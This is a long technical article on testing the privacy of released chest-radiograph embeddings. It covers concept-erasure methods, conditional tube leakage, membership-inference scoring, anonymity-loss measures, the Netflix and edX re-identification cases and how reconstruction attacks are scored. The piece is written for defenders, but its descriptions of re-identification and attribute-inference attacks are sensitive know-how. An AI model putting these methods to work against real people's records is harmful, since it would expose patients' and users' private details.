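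One direction of the proof assumes that the tube images and the other images have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average vector, so its average output is the same for both groups. The usual training penalties are convex, so the average penalty within each group is at least as high as it would be if every image received the group's average output. The classifier therefore cannot do better than one constant output for all images.

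LEACE makes the averages equal in four steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from each vector.
2. Rescale the result so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening.
3. Find the part of each vector that lies along the line joining the tube and no-tube averages.
4. Undo the rescaling of that part and subtract it from the original vector.

For a yes-or-no attribute, LEACE removes one direction. The vectors from He and colleagues have 768 numbers, so 767 directions remain. Among all linear formulas that achieve guardedness, LEACE changes the vectors least. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase gender from vectors of short biographies. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

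The theorem explains why a linear probe trained and scored on the fitting data gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Once the averages are equal, training produces a probe that gives every image the same score, so every pair is tied.

A linear score can still separate two groups better than chance when their averages are equal. Suppose the only four tube images score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and all other images score 0. Both groups average zero, but if we pair each tube image with each other image, the tube image scores higher in three quarters of the pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. More importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear attackers, and it holds exactly only for the records used to fit the eraser.

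### Tubes that survive erasure

He and colleagues applied LEACE to vectors from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on other hospitals' chest radiographs, and attacked the result. They also tested an eraser of their own, which the next part of the argument will explain. All figures are AUROCs on new patients, and the ceiling is 0.886:

| | Unprotected | LEACE | Their own eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tube attack | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
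| Conditional tube attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Conditional tube attack, linear only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax detector, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax detector, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the vectors pass both usual checks. The linear probe scores 0.5 on the fitting data, and the ordinary attack scores 0.804, below the ceiling. Even a neural pneumothorax detector reaches only 0.880 when its scores are used to rank images by how likely they are to show a tube.

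After LEACE erasure, the conditional attack still scores 0.771, with an interval from 0.744 to 0.797. An attack that had learned nothing would rarely exceed 0.578 on these data. Given two images with the same diagnosis, only one of which shows a tube, the attacker picks the one with the tube 77% of the time, compared with 87% before erasure. LEACE removed only about a quarter of the attacker's advantage over guessing.

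LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax detector's score from 0.907 to 0.731, while the neural network's score barely fell. The diagnosis was therefore still in the vectors, but in a form that linear classifiers could no longer use well. The linear detector's performance fell most for patients whom doctors had treated with a tube. Its score for distinguishing pneumothoraces with a tube from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from 0.949 to 0.614. For pneumothoraces without a tube, the score fell from 0.886 to 0.808.

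### Why global and conditional protection conflict

Take a detector that fires for 90% of patients with a pneumothorax and 10% of the others, whether or not they have a tube. It reveals nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis. But because most tube patients have a pneumothorax, it fires for 80% of them and for only 19% of everybody else. In general, the gap between the two groups' average scores is

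*b* × (average score with a pneumothorax − average score without one),

which in this example is 0.77 × 0.8, or about 0.62.

Global guardedness, which LEACE enforces over all patients at once, requires this gap to be zero for every linear score. When *b* isn't zero, the gap can be zero in only two ways. Either the score has the same average for patients with and without a pneumothorax, which makes it nearly useless for diagnosis, or its average differs between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis, which is conditional leakage. The drop for treated pneumothoraces is an example of the second, because erasure lowered the scores of patients with a tube to cancel the natural gap.

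He and colleagues turn this reasoning into a forecast of the cost. Let Δ be the distance between the detector's average scores for patients with and without a pneumothorax, in standard deviations. Assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width and that Δ is the same with and without a tube. After erasure, the AUROC for treated pneumothoraces against images with neither condition should be

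Φ( (1 − *b*) Δ / √2 ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Without the factor (1 − *b*), the formula gives the AUROC before erasure. Starting from 0.886 and a *b* of 0.77, it predicts 0.61, close to the 0.614 that they measured. The closeness is partly luck, because erasure also made the detector worse within each group. For the loss from all pairs that differ in both diagnosis and tube, their fuller calculation predicted 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128. A hospital can make this calculation from the unprotected vectors and decide whether global erasure is worth trying.

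Better global erasers have the same conflict. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, by Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), describes SPLICE, which hides the attribute from linear classifiers while exactly preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label. Its results differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers, both the pneumothorax detector and the tube attacker. Holstege and colleagues had proved that the two erasers lead to identical predictions if the recipient retrains a linear classifier without a penalty on large weights. SPLICE helps mainly when recipients keep an existing classifier or train with such a penalty.

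Nonlinear erasers are designed to go further and make the vector statistically independent of the attribute, so that no attacker of any kind can infer the attribute from the vector alone. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a series of encoders that gradually reduce a measure of dependence between the vector and the attribute. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to produce an erased vector from which a second network can rebuild the original, given the attribute. They prove that if the rebuilding is perfect and the erased vector is independent of the attribute, the eraser has removed the attribute and nothing else.

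Their proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, but tubes and pneumothorax are not independent. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible without independence. Small departures from it did little harm in their simulations, but a *b* of 0.77 is not a small departure. The general version, proved by He and colleagues, is that whenever *b* isn't zero, a release that is independent of the attribute and still carries information about the task must leak the attribute among people with the same task label.

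In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) define perfect erasure as leaving zero information about the attribute. They calculate that the erased vector can then keep no more information than the uncertainty that remains about the original vector once the attribute is known. This limit applies to the total information kept, not to what an attacker could learn by combining the erased vector with a diagnosis.

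One protection made conditional leakage worse. It subtracts the average difference between tube images and other images from each tube patient's vector, so that the two groups have the same average across all patients. But most of that difference comes from pneumothorax, which tube patients have far more often. Among pneumothorax patients, the subtraction therefore moves those with a tube far from those without one, which reveals which patients have a tube. A neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.877 without protection to 0.944 with it on RAD-DINO's vectors, and from 0.803 to 0.946 on another encoder's vectors.

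### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues respond by changing what the eraser has to achieve. The covariance between the vector and the tube, which linear classifiers rely on, is the sum of a part within each diagnosis and a part that the diagnosis itself creates:

Cov(*E*, *Z*) = (1 − *q*) *c*₀ + *q* *c*₁ + *q* (1 − *q*) (*r*₁ − *r*₀) (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

*q* is the share of images with a pneumothorax. Subscript 1 refers to these images and subscript 0 to the others. Within each group, *c* is the covariance between the vector and the presence of a tube, *r* is the share of images with a tube, and *m* is the average vector.

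LEACE sets the whole sum to zero. A linear detector needs the average vectors for the two diagnoses to differ. If they still do, the last term is not zero, so *c*₀ or *c*₁ must be nonzero to cancel it. The new eraser, task-conditional LEACE, sets *c*₀ and *c*₁ to zero and leaves the last term alone. It applies the LEACE procedure to two attributes instead of one, "tube among patients with a pneumothorax" and "tube among the rest", so it removes up to two directions.

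The hospital needs labels for tubes and pneumothorax to fit the eraser, but then applies one formula to every vector without knowing the patient's diagnosis. Eid and colleagues also erase within each task class, but they fit a separate formula for each class, and their receiver has to predict the class to choose one.

On the radiographs, the new eraser cut the linear detector's loss from 0.176 to 0.042. Some of this gain could have come from letting the detector keep using tubes as a clue to pneumothorax, but not all of it, because the new eraser also beat LEACE on images without a tube (0.854 against 0.808). The conditional tube attack scored 0.767, almost the same as after LEACE.

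Conditional leakage was no higher after the new eraser than after LEACE, although the ordinary attack scored 0.857 after the new eraser and 0.804 after LEACE. The whole difference in attack scores comes from inference that the diagnosis already permits. A hospital that looked only at the ordinary attack would have wrongly concluded that the new eraser leaks more.

Neither eraser stopped the neural network attack. The linear attack also kept some success within each diagnosis after the new eraser, which is designed to prevent this, mainly because the direction for patients without a pneumothorax was estimated from only about 100 images with a tube. When He and colleagues instead fitted the new eraser on the released vectors, excluding those the attacker trained on, the linear attack scored 0.502 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.483 among those with one. After LEACE fitted in the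 same way, it still scored 0.564 and 0.530, as the formula predicts. The neural network's conditional score fell to 0.655 with the new eraser, compared with 0.740 with LEACE.

They ran this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory. It still suggests that a hospital with a fixed collection to publish should fit its eraser on that collection and refit the eraser when it adds patients.

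### The same test on faces

One pair of medical labels provides only one value of *b*. To cover a range, He and colleagues chose 85 pairs from the labels in the CelebA photographs and treated one label in each pair as the task and the other as the private attribute. The strongest pair was "smiling" and "high cheekbones", with a *b* of 0.684, and most pairs had little association. These are the results after LEACE, averaged over the pairs, for vectors from four encoders:

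| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, on the images that fitted the eraser | exactly 0.5 |
| Linear classifier, on new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Neural network, on new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |
| Conditional attack, on new people | 0.860 to 0.900 |

The linear classifier's small excess on new people is about what chance in the fitting data would produce. A rough formula from He and colleagues gives the AUROC that this kind of error allows, based on the vector length and the number of fitting images. For a label that a fifth of the faces have, with 768 numbers per vector and about 93,000 images, it gives 0.56.

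The neural network succeeds because it finds patterns that LEACE isn't designed to remove, not because of sampling error. LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage in place, compared with three quarters in the radiographs. The attacker had roughly eight times as many training images here, which may partly explain the difference.

The ordinary and conditional scores in the table differ by only 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 for the third of the pairs with the strongest association. In this test, using a neural network changed the scores enormously, while scoring within each task class had little effect. A hospital whose private attribute has little to do with the task would have learned most of what it needed from an ordinary attack with a strong model, unless its release behaved like the coin-toss example. It would have to run the conditional attack to rule that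 out.

The new eraser helped where the theory predicts. In the most strongly associated third of the pairs, it removed about two thirds of the detector's loss on pairs of images that differ in both labels. In the most weakly associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions when one is enough. He and colleagues had stated in advance that it would reduce this loss over all 85 pairs. The average did fall, but the drop was not statistically significant after they corrected for running twelve tests. Conditional leakage was slightly lower than after LEACE, by 0.004 to 0.009.

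### What counts as the authorised task

The face images show how widely the pattern holds, but labels such as high cheekbones don't need hiding. The evidence from a real release comes from one pair of labels in one hospital's images, with 34 images per test round that show a tube and no pneumothorax. He and colleagues studied only yes-or-no labels and linear erasers. For hospitals facing nonlinear attackers, they recommend either a nonlinear eraser that works within each task class, which they do not provide, or access restrictions and data use agreements.

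The yes-or-no label also affects what the score of 0.771 means. Doctors are more likely to insert a tube when the lung has collapsed further, so a vector that records the size of the collapse helps an attacker guess who had a tube, even if the encoder never detected one. The conditional AUROC counts this as leakage because the task label records only whether there is a pneumothorax. If the hospital had also authorised recipients to estimate the size, the same inference would count as permitted. The hospital would have to specify before the attack whether the authorised task includes size, and it would need size labels to compare patients with similar-sized collapses.

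## What if only a few records are exposed?

The scores so far are averages over many patients, and an average can stay close to chance even when the release fully exposes a few people. Suppose half of 1,000 people have a private attribute, and an attacker can tell with certainty whether 20 of them have it but must guess at random for the other 980. On average, the attacker is right for 20 + 490 = 510 people, which gives an accuracy of 51% and an AUROC of 0.52. Guessing at random for all 1,000 people gives 51% or better more than a quarter of the time, so a tester would probably attribute the result to luck.

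Another attacker could reach 51% by guessing slightly better than chance on every record. That attack would be nearly worthless, because no single guess could be trusted. The 20 certain guesses are dangerous only because the attacker knows which ones they are. If the attacker couldn't tell them from the coin tosses, each of the 1,000 guesses would have a 51% chance of being right.

### Two film fans and three students

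Netflix published about an eighth of its subscribers' ratings, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov describe an attack on these data in *How To Break Anonymity of the Netflix Prize Dataset*. They collected the public ratings of about 50 users of IMDb, a film website, and scored every Netflix record by how well its ratings and dates matched each user's, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. For two users, the best match scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the second best. For nearly all the others, the gap was at most 2. One of the matched records suggested the person's political and religious views, which the IMDb ratings did not reveal.

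Two in 50 is not an estimate of how many subscribers were at risk, because many of the IMDb users were probably not in the release and the rest may have rated different films on the two sites. In a simulation, Narayanan and Shmatikov gave the attacker eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates up to 14 days off. That was enough to single out 99% of the records.

Harvard and MIT published the records of 476,532 students on edX, their online course platform, after altering the data so that each student would share certain combinations of details with at least four others. In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022), Aloni Cohen picked 135 students who could still be singled out by the certificates they had earned plus at most one of gender, birth year and location. Cohen searched LinkedIn for people who listed the same certificates and found three matches.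 The edX records showed that each of these people had also failed to complete a course. An ethics board did not allow Cohen to contact them, so the matches are unconfirmed. Cohen was 90% to 95% confident in them, with the remaining doubt mainly due to LinkedIn giving only rough clues to age and location.

A tester who scored these attacks by the share of targets they identified would report 4% and 2% and might call both releases safe. Francis uses the attacks to argue that a measure has to detect the small group about whom the attacker is nearly always right.

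### Ranking the guesses

To find that group, the tester has the attack attach a confidence score to every guess, sorts the guesses, and checks how often the most confident ones are right. In the example of 1,000 people:

| Guesses the attacker keeps | Right | Precision | Share of people guessed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 most confident | 20 | 100% | 2% |
| 100 most confident | 60 | 60% | 10% |
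| All 1,000 | 510 | 51% | 100% |

This is precision at a given recall. Recall usually means the share of, say, tube patients that the attack finds, but Francis uses it to mean the share of targets about whom the attacker makes any guess, right or wrong. The last column of the table gives that share.

In membership tests, the usual score is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The tester raises the threshold until the attack wrongly labels only, say, 0.1% of non-members as members, then reports the share of members it still finds. The practice goes back to *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which tested a popular attack on a model trained with 25,000 photographs. The attack labels a photograph a member when the model's loss on it is low. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of photographs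 with the lowest losses. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. It recognised non-members well, since every photograph among the 1% with the highest losses was one.

One attack is designed for low false-positive rates, where it found about ten times as many training records as earlier attacks. The attacker trains many models, some with a given record and some without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's losses on that record. The attacker then checks which curve better explains the target model's loss on the record.

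The score has since become the standard metric, according to *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025). *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) relates it to European data protection law, under which the test is whether singling a person out is "reasonably likely". *LeakBoost* (2026) reports it with the area under the low-false-positive part of the ROC curve, and includes the full AUROC mainly for comparison with older work.

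AUROC is a poor substitute for the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Three of the membership attacks that Askari and Golnari ran on chest X-ray classifiers had AUROCs between 0.692 and 0.698, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacks identified 1.6%, 2.9% and 4.8% of the members.

Measuring performance at a low false-positive rate requires a large test set. Each fifth of the Dunedin radiographs has about 3,560 images without a tube, so a rate of 0.1% allows three or four false positives. One unusual image could move the threshold and change the score considerably.

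Francis argues in *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) that such scores make it hard to judge the actual risk because they ignore how common members are. If an attack finds 4.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and half of the candidates are members, 98% of the records it flags are members. If only one candidate in 1,000 is a member, less than 5% of the flagged records are. Carlini and colleagues chose the true-positive rate because it doesn't depend on how common members are, which testers often don't know. A hospital knows how common chest tubes are in its own data, so it can report precision as well.

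### One number for precision and recall

An attack that is 90% precise on 20% of people may be worse or better than one that is 95% precise on 5%. Francis's 2025 measure turns such pairs into a single number and compares it with a baseline:

1. For each target, an attack predictor gets the protected data and the facts the attacker knows. It returns a guess at the unknown fact and a confidence score.
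2. A baseline predictor guesses the same fact from the original data without the target, and also returns a confidence score.
3. The tester sets several thresholds for each predictor and ignores the guesses below them. Every threshold gives a precision *P* and a recall *R*.
4. The tester combines each pair into a precision-recall coefficient (PRC) and keeps the highest one for the attack and the highest for the baseline.

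The formula is

PRC = *P* × (1 − (log *R* / log *R*min)^*α*)

as long as *R* is above *R*min, and PRC = *R* otherwise. Francis sets *R*min to 0.0001 and *α* to 3. With these values, recall matters little until it is very low. The bracket is 1 when the attacker guesses about everyone, 0.88 at a recall of 1% and 0.58 at 0.1%. The familiar F1 score would not work here, because it treats perfect guesses about 10% of people as no worse than guesses about everyone that are right 10% of the time.

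The anonymity loss coefficient is then

(PRC of attack − PRC of baseline) / (1 − PRC of baseline),

which has the same form as the risk *R* of Giomi and colleagues. Francis considers a loss below 0.5 safe, calls a loss above 0.75 serious, and treats anything between them as potentially at risk.

For the 1,000 people, the 20 certain guesses have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.02, so their PRC is 0.92. If the baseline scores 0.5, the loss is 0.85. Without ranking, the PRC would be 0.51 and the loss 0.02.

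### What the experiment found

Francis tried the measure with a simple attack called best row match. The attacker finds the rows in the protected table that most resemble the target on the known facts, and guesses the most common value of the unknown fact among them. Confidence is higher when the rows closely resemble the target and agree with one another. With released vectors, an attacker could do much the same by looking up the nearest neighbours of a patient's radiograph.

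Francis ran 8,883 attacks on nine public tables protected by swapping values between rows. Each attack tried to infer one unknown column from some known ones, and Francis scored it with the new measure and with a version of the earlier method. The earlier method uses no confidence scores and computes its baseline by running the same attack on protected data that excludes the target. When 80% of values were swapped, both methods rated every attack safe. When 20% were swapped, the new measure rated 2,154 attacks at risk and 110 serious that the earlier method had rated safe, together 25.5% of all attacks. The earlier method flagged 136 attacks that the new one did not.

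Francis also ran the new measure without ranking the guesses, which meant it counted a guess about everyone. This version missed 1,522 of the attacks that the full measure flagged, so most of the difference from the earlier method seems to come from the ranking.

These counts show how often two measures disagree, and Francis assumes the newer one is right. That is reasonable where the attack really was more precise on a small group, but no independent evidence shows which of the 2,264 attacks would have harmed anybody.

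### Arbitrary weights and small groups

The result depends on *α*. Lowering *α* from 3 to 1 reduces the loss for the 1,000 people from 0.85 to 0.15, which changes the rating from serious to safe, although the attack still exposes the same 20 people. Francis acknowledges that no evidence supports thresholds, because he knows of no report of a malicious attack on anonymised data that would reveal what attackers find worthwhile.

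The treatment of very low recall is also debatable. If an attack is 96% precise for one person in 1,000 and the baseline is 20% precise at the same recall, the loss is about 0.5. Francis regards this as safe, arguing that hardly anyone would bother with an attack that yields nothing 999 times in 1,000. This makes sense for an attacker targeting one particular person, but someone who holds all 19,237 Dunedin vectors could run the attack on each with little effort and keep the 19 or so confident guesses.

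The tester must also decide which population to use when computing recall. Cohen's three matches are 2.2% of the 135 students chosen as targets, and Cohen's precision estimate then gives a PRC of about 0.86. If recall is computed over everyone in the release, it falls far below *R*min and the PRC is practically zero. Francis allows both calculations when the tester picks the targets in advance.

A tester must attack many people to confirm that a small group is exposed. With 20 correct guesses out of 20, the 95% interval for precision runs from 84% to 100%. By default, Francis accepts a precision only if its interval is no wider than 10 points, which takes at least 35 guesses even if all are right. To make 35 guesses at a recall of 2%, the tester would have to attack about 1,750 people. The runs with 20% swapping averaged 491 guesses, so a typical run could not have confirmed the exposure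 of a group much smaller than 7% of the targets.

### The risk to one patient

Ranking finds people whom the attack is confident about in one run. To estimate the risk to a particular person, Knolle and colleagues repeated the whole experiment many times. They trained 200 diagnostic models on each of seven medical datasets, each time on a random half of the patients, so that every patient was in the training data of about 100 models. For each record, they compared the models' confidence in the two groups:

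AUROC = Φ( (*μ*in − *μ*out) / √(*σ*²in + *σ*²out) )

*μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence, calculated separately for models trained with the record ("in") and without it ("out"). If the standard deviations are equal and the means are two standard deviations apart, the record's AUROC is 0.92.

On all seven datasets, the attack was nearly perfect for a few patients, even though its AUROC over all records was close to chance. Larger models made this worse. On a collection of skin photographs, the attack scored 0.95 or more for no patients with the smallest model and for one in ten with the largest.

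Some groups were also overrepresented among the most exposed 1% of records. In a set of emergency department records, patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were 126% more common in this group than in the data as a whole. Black patients were 31% more common, and cancer patients 18%.

Knolle and colleagues give each patient the score of their most exposed record, because an attacker needs only one. Askari and Golnari used the same design and show that it makes patients with more images look more exposed, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high. The number of images alone explained 19% to 33% of the variation in patients' scores, but mostly 4% or less when scores were averaged over each patient's images. When Askari and Golnari shuffled the membership labels, about 1% of patients scored above 0.606 by chance, so a patient's score of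 0.9 is well beyond that level.

A hospital could similarly repeat the tube attack, training the attacker on different patients each time and recording how often it is right about each person. Those rates could mislead, since an attacker that always answers "no tube" is right every time about most patients. The worrying cases are patients with tubes whom the attack repeatedly identifies while rarely flagging anyone else.

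The usual practice of averaging a record's risk over many randomly drawn datasets can also hide a risk. A patient with a rare implant may stand out in one hospital's data but be one of hundreds in a specialist centre's. *Lost in the Averages* (2024) reports that this averaging wrongly classes a substantial number of records as low risk, and proposes keeping the actual dataset fixed and varying only the model's random starting values.

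### Choosing whom to test

Testing random records is a poor way to find a few exposed patients. If 19 of the 19,237 radiographs are exposed, a test on 500 random images has a 60% chance of including none of them. Random targets would also have worked poorly for the synthetic data that Stadler and colleagues tested, which exposed mainly outliers. A tester should therefore also attack likely outliers and report those results separately from the average.

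Askari and Golnari's results suggest checking patients with many findings, rare findings or vectors with few close neighbours, who tended to be the most exposed to membership inference. But when Askari and Golnari did not use each patient's highest score, these and the other features they measured left most of the variation between patients unexplained. A tester who checks only obvious outliers will therefore miss some exposed people.

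Attackers can also choose their targets. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) describe an attacker who has a trained model but no labelled examples. As in Jayaraman and Evans's tests, the attacker tries each sensitive value, such as "married" and "single", and watches how the model's confidence changes. The attacker then concentrates on groups where the change is large, because the model has probably learned a strong link there between the sensitive attribute and its prediction. Strong links within a group also make imputation easier, so part of the attack's success may not be a leak about the individuals.

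One attack is not enough to find everyone at risk. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* shows that different attacks expose different members, even when they perform similarly on average. A tester can run several attacks and count a person as exposed if any of them is confident and right. Each additional attack also adds false alarms, so the tester has to measure the false-positive rate of the combined attacks.

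## What do reconstruction measures add?

A test for tubes, hospitals or membership covers only the facts the tester thought of. A chest radiograph may also show a pacemaker, an old rib fracture or breastbone wires from heart surgery, and the hospital may not have listed any of these as private. An attacker who can rebuild the radiograph from its vector sees all of them.

Rebuilding the image adds nothing in principle for a fact that the hospital has listed. The attacker computes the image from the vector, so the image cannot reveal more about the patient's tube than the vector does. But rebuilding can help in practice if an attacker has plenty of radiographs and no tube labels, because they can train a model to rebuild images and then run an ordinary tube detector on them.

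### Training a decoder

A model that turns vectors back into records is called a decoder. The tester builds it much like the tube classifier, with the whole record as the right answer:

1. Collect radiographs of people outside the test set, run them through the encoder and apply the hospital's protection.
2. Train the decoder *D* to reduce the average of ‖*x* − *D*(*e*)‖², the squared difference between each record *x* and the decoder's output for its vector *e*.
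3. Freeze the decoder, run it on the test patients' vectors and compare the output with their radiographs.

Many different radiographs can have nearly the same vector. The decoder with the smallest squared error outputs their average, which is why rebuilt images often look blurred. If the vectors contain no information about the radiographs, this decoder outputs the average radiograph for every patient.

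The average record is therefore the natural baseline, and the tester can report

share recovered = 1 − (decoder's error / error of guessing the average record).

The share of variation between patients that a decoder recovers is 0 if it has learned nothing about individuals and 1 if it makes a perfect copy. Radiographs look much alike, so a decoder can have a small error and still recover little of this variation. If guessing the average radiograph gives an error of 0.025, a decoder with an error of 0.02 has recovered only a fifth of the variation.

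The best guess without seeing the representation depends on how error is scored. The mean gives the lowest squared error, the median gives the lowest absolute error, and the most common value gives the lowest share of wrong answers. If recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis, the average radiograph of patients with the same diagnosis is a stricter baseline.

Some attacks avoid the blur with a generator, a model trained on public images to produce only realistic ones. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten attacks that rebuild a model's training images. Three of them search a generator's output for images that the attacked model classifies with high confidence, and these three gave the best-looking faces. The attacks start from a model instead of released vectors, but in both cases a sharp detail may come from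 the generator and not from the private record.

### Scoring a rebuilt image

Testers mostly use four scores:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. Identical images score 0.
- Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is 10 log10(*L*² / MSE), where *L* is the largest possible pixel value. If *L* is 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30. Higher is closer.
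- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images and averages the results. It runs from −1 to 1, and identical images score 1.
- Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a network trained to recognise objects and measures how far apart the network's internal features are. Its weights come from people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0.

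For two patches *x* and *y*, SSIM is

(2*μ*x*μ*y + *c*₁)(2*σ*xy + *c*₂) / ((*μ*²x + *μ*²y + *c*₁)(*σ*²x + *σ*²y + *c*₂)),

where *μ* is a patch's average brightness, *σ*² its variance and *σ*xy the covariance of the two patches. The small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by zero.

MSE and PSNR compare brightness pixel by pixel. A copy shifted by a few pixels scores badly, although a doctor could read it just as well, and a blurred copy can score quite well. SSIM gives more weight to matching edges and texture. LPIPS tolerates small shifts and penalises blur, but its network was trained on everyday photographs and may respond weakly to a thin grey tube.

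### Good scores for bad releases

Reconstruction scores and attribute scores can support opposite conclusions. In a hypothetical collection of radiographs with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), guessing the average radiograph gives an MSE of 0.05, and 7.4% of the images show a tube, as in the Dunedin collection.

Suppose the hospital publishes a single bit per patient, 1 for a tube and 0 for no tube. The best decoder can only output the average image of the tube patients or the average image of the others. At each pixel, the bit lowers the squared error by *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², where *p* is the share of tube patients and *d* is the difference between the two averages. If the averages differ only in the 1% of pixels where tubes lie, and by 0.2 there, the MSE falls by 0.00003.

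Suppose the hospital instead publishes the radiographs themselves, with that 1% of pixels set to black. If those pixels were mid-grey (0.5), each adds a squared error of 0.25, and the MSE is 0.0025.

| What the hospital publishes | MSE | PSNR | Accuracy of the best tube guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 13.0 dB | 92.6% |
| Only the tube bit | 0.04997 | 13.0 dB | 100% |
| The image with the tube area blacked out | 0.0025 | 26.0 dB | About 92.6% |

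Reconstruction error rates the bit as safe as publishing nothing and the blacked-out image as very unsafe. For hiding the tube, the opposite is true. The last figure assumes that the rest of the image reveals the tube only through the diagnosis, which helps rank patients by how likely they are to have a tube but doesn't improve the accuracy of predicting it. The hospital also has to black out the same area in every image, because a black patch that appeared only where there was a tube would reveal the tube.

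The blacked-out image also poses a privacy risk, because it still shows the pacemaker and an attacker could probably match it to another radiograph of the same patient.

The same disagreement arises in tables. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a medical attribute with four values, two of which mean that the patient needs medication. An organisation hides the exact value by publishing only which of two pairs it belongs to. Pairing the two medication values with each other reveals who needs medication, while pairing each of them with one of the other values hides it. A common measure of information loss gives both schemes 0.5. If the four values are equally common, reconstruction doesn't distinguish the schemes either, because an attacker guesses the exact value correctly half of the time under both.

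Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, found the same problem in attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions to rebuild private records. An imperfect picture of a face may still identify the person, and a high SSIM may come mostly from the background. They recommend reporting a privacy score next to the reconstruction score, such as how accurately the attacker can re-identify people or infer a sensitive attribute. They also recommend reporting each result as an improvement over what the attacker could have guessed from prior knowledge or from the model's prediction alone.

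### Image scores and human judgement

*Privacy Partitioning* (2018) used MSE, SSIM and a learned distance similar to LPIPS as stand-ins for privacy, partly because SSIM had agreed well with people's ratings of image quality. But a poor-quality image can still reveal private information. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) compared scores such as PSNR with people's judgments of whether rebuilt images leaked information from the originals, and found only weak agreement. SemSim, a measure trained on such judgments, agreed with people much better on five test sets, including for attacks and types of image that differed from those in its training. It still depends on what its annotators notice, and people who can recognise a dog in a blurred photograph may overlook a chest tube in a medical image.

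The scores also conflict with one another. Wen and colleagues attacked a model trained on 20,000 face photographs and scored the results with SSIM and Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares two whole sets of images by the average and spread of features that a standard network computes.

| Attack | FID (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-Face | 336.9 | 0.023 |
| DeepDream | 370.4 | 0.346 |
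| DeepInversion | 234.7 | 0.153 |
| Inv-Alignment | 357.9 | 0.328 |

Inv-Alignment is closest to the hospital's test because it trains a decoder on the model's outputs. Its images clearly show faces and some of DeepInversion's are hard to make out, but DeepInversion has a much better FID.

All the scores can also be wrong in the same direction. Wen and colleagues tested PLGMI, one of the attacks that use a generator, on models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 photographs. FID, SSIM, PSNR and MSE were all better for the largest training set than for the smallest, which is surprising because a model trained on few photographs memorises more about each.

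Wen and colleagues then took 1,000 faces that were in every training set. For each face, they showed the language model GPT-4o the original and six rebuilt versions, one per training set. They asked it five times which version was most similar to the original and took the majority answer. GPT-4o chose the version from the smallest set for 325 faces and the version from the largest set for 68. Two other language models showed a similar trend on a variant of the attack. These answers fit the expectation about memorisation better than the image scores do, but they are about resemblance, and none of the three models was asked whether the image exposed anything private.

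A classifier can also judge reconstructions in place of a human observer. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, rebuilt faces from a face-recognition model and counted an attack as successful if a separate classifier recognised the right person. They used a separate classifier because an attack can produce meaningless patterns that the attacked model recognises with high confidence. Wen and colleagues show that separate classifiers can fail too, giving a confidence above 0.9 to images that look like noise. A hospital that runs a tube detector on rebuilt radiographs should also have a radiologist look at some of them.

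### Recovered or invented details

The radiologist may see a tube in a reconstructed image only because the decoder has learned how often tubes accompany a collapsed lung. Some of those patients will have a tube, so the tester has to compare the reconstruction's accuracy with that of a guess from the diagnosis alone.

A shuffled control measures how much of the reconstruction score comes from what the decoder has learned about radiographs in general. The tester gives the decoder another patient's vector and scores the output against the original patient's radiograph. If the score is hardly worse than with the right vector, the decoder is relying on the general appearance of chests and getting little information about this patient from the vector.

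Wen and colleagues used a planted mark for a similar purpose, adding a black square to the corner of some training photographs and checking whether each attack reproduced it. An attack cannot guess the square from the rest of the picture. DeepInversion and one of the attacks that use a generator reproduced it clearly. Inv-Alignment never did, even though its auxiliary data included photographs with the square.

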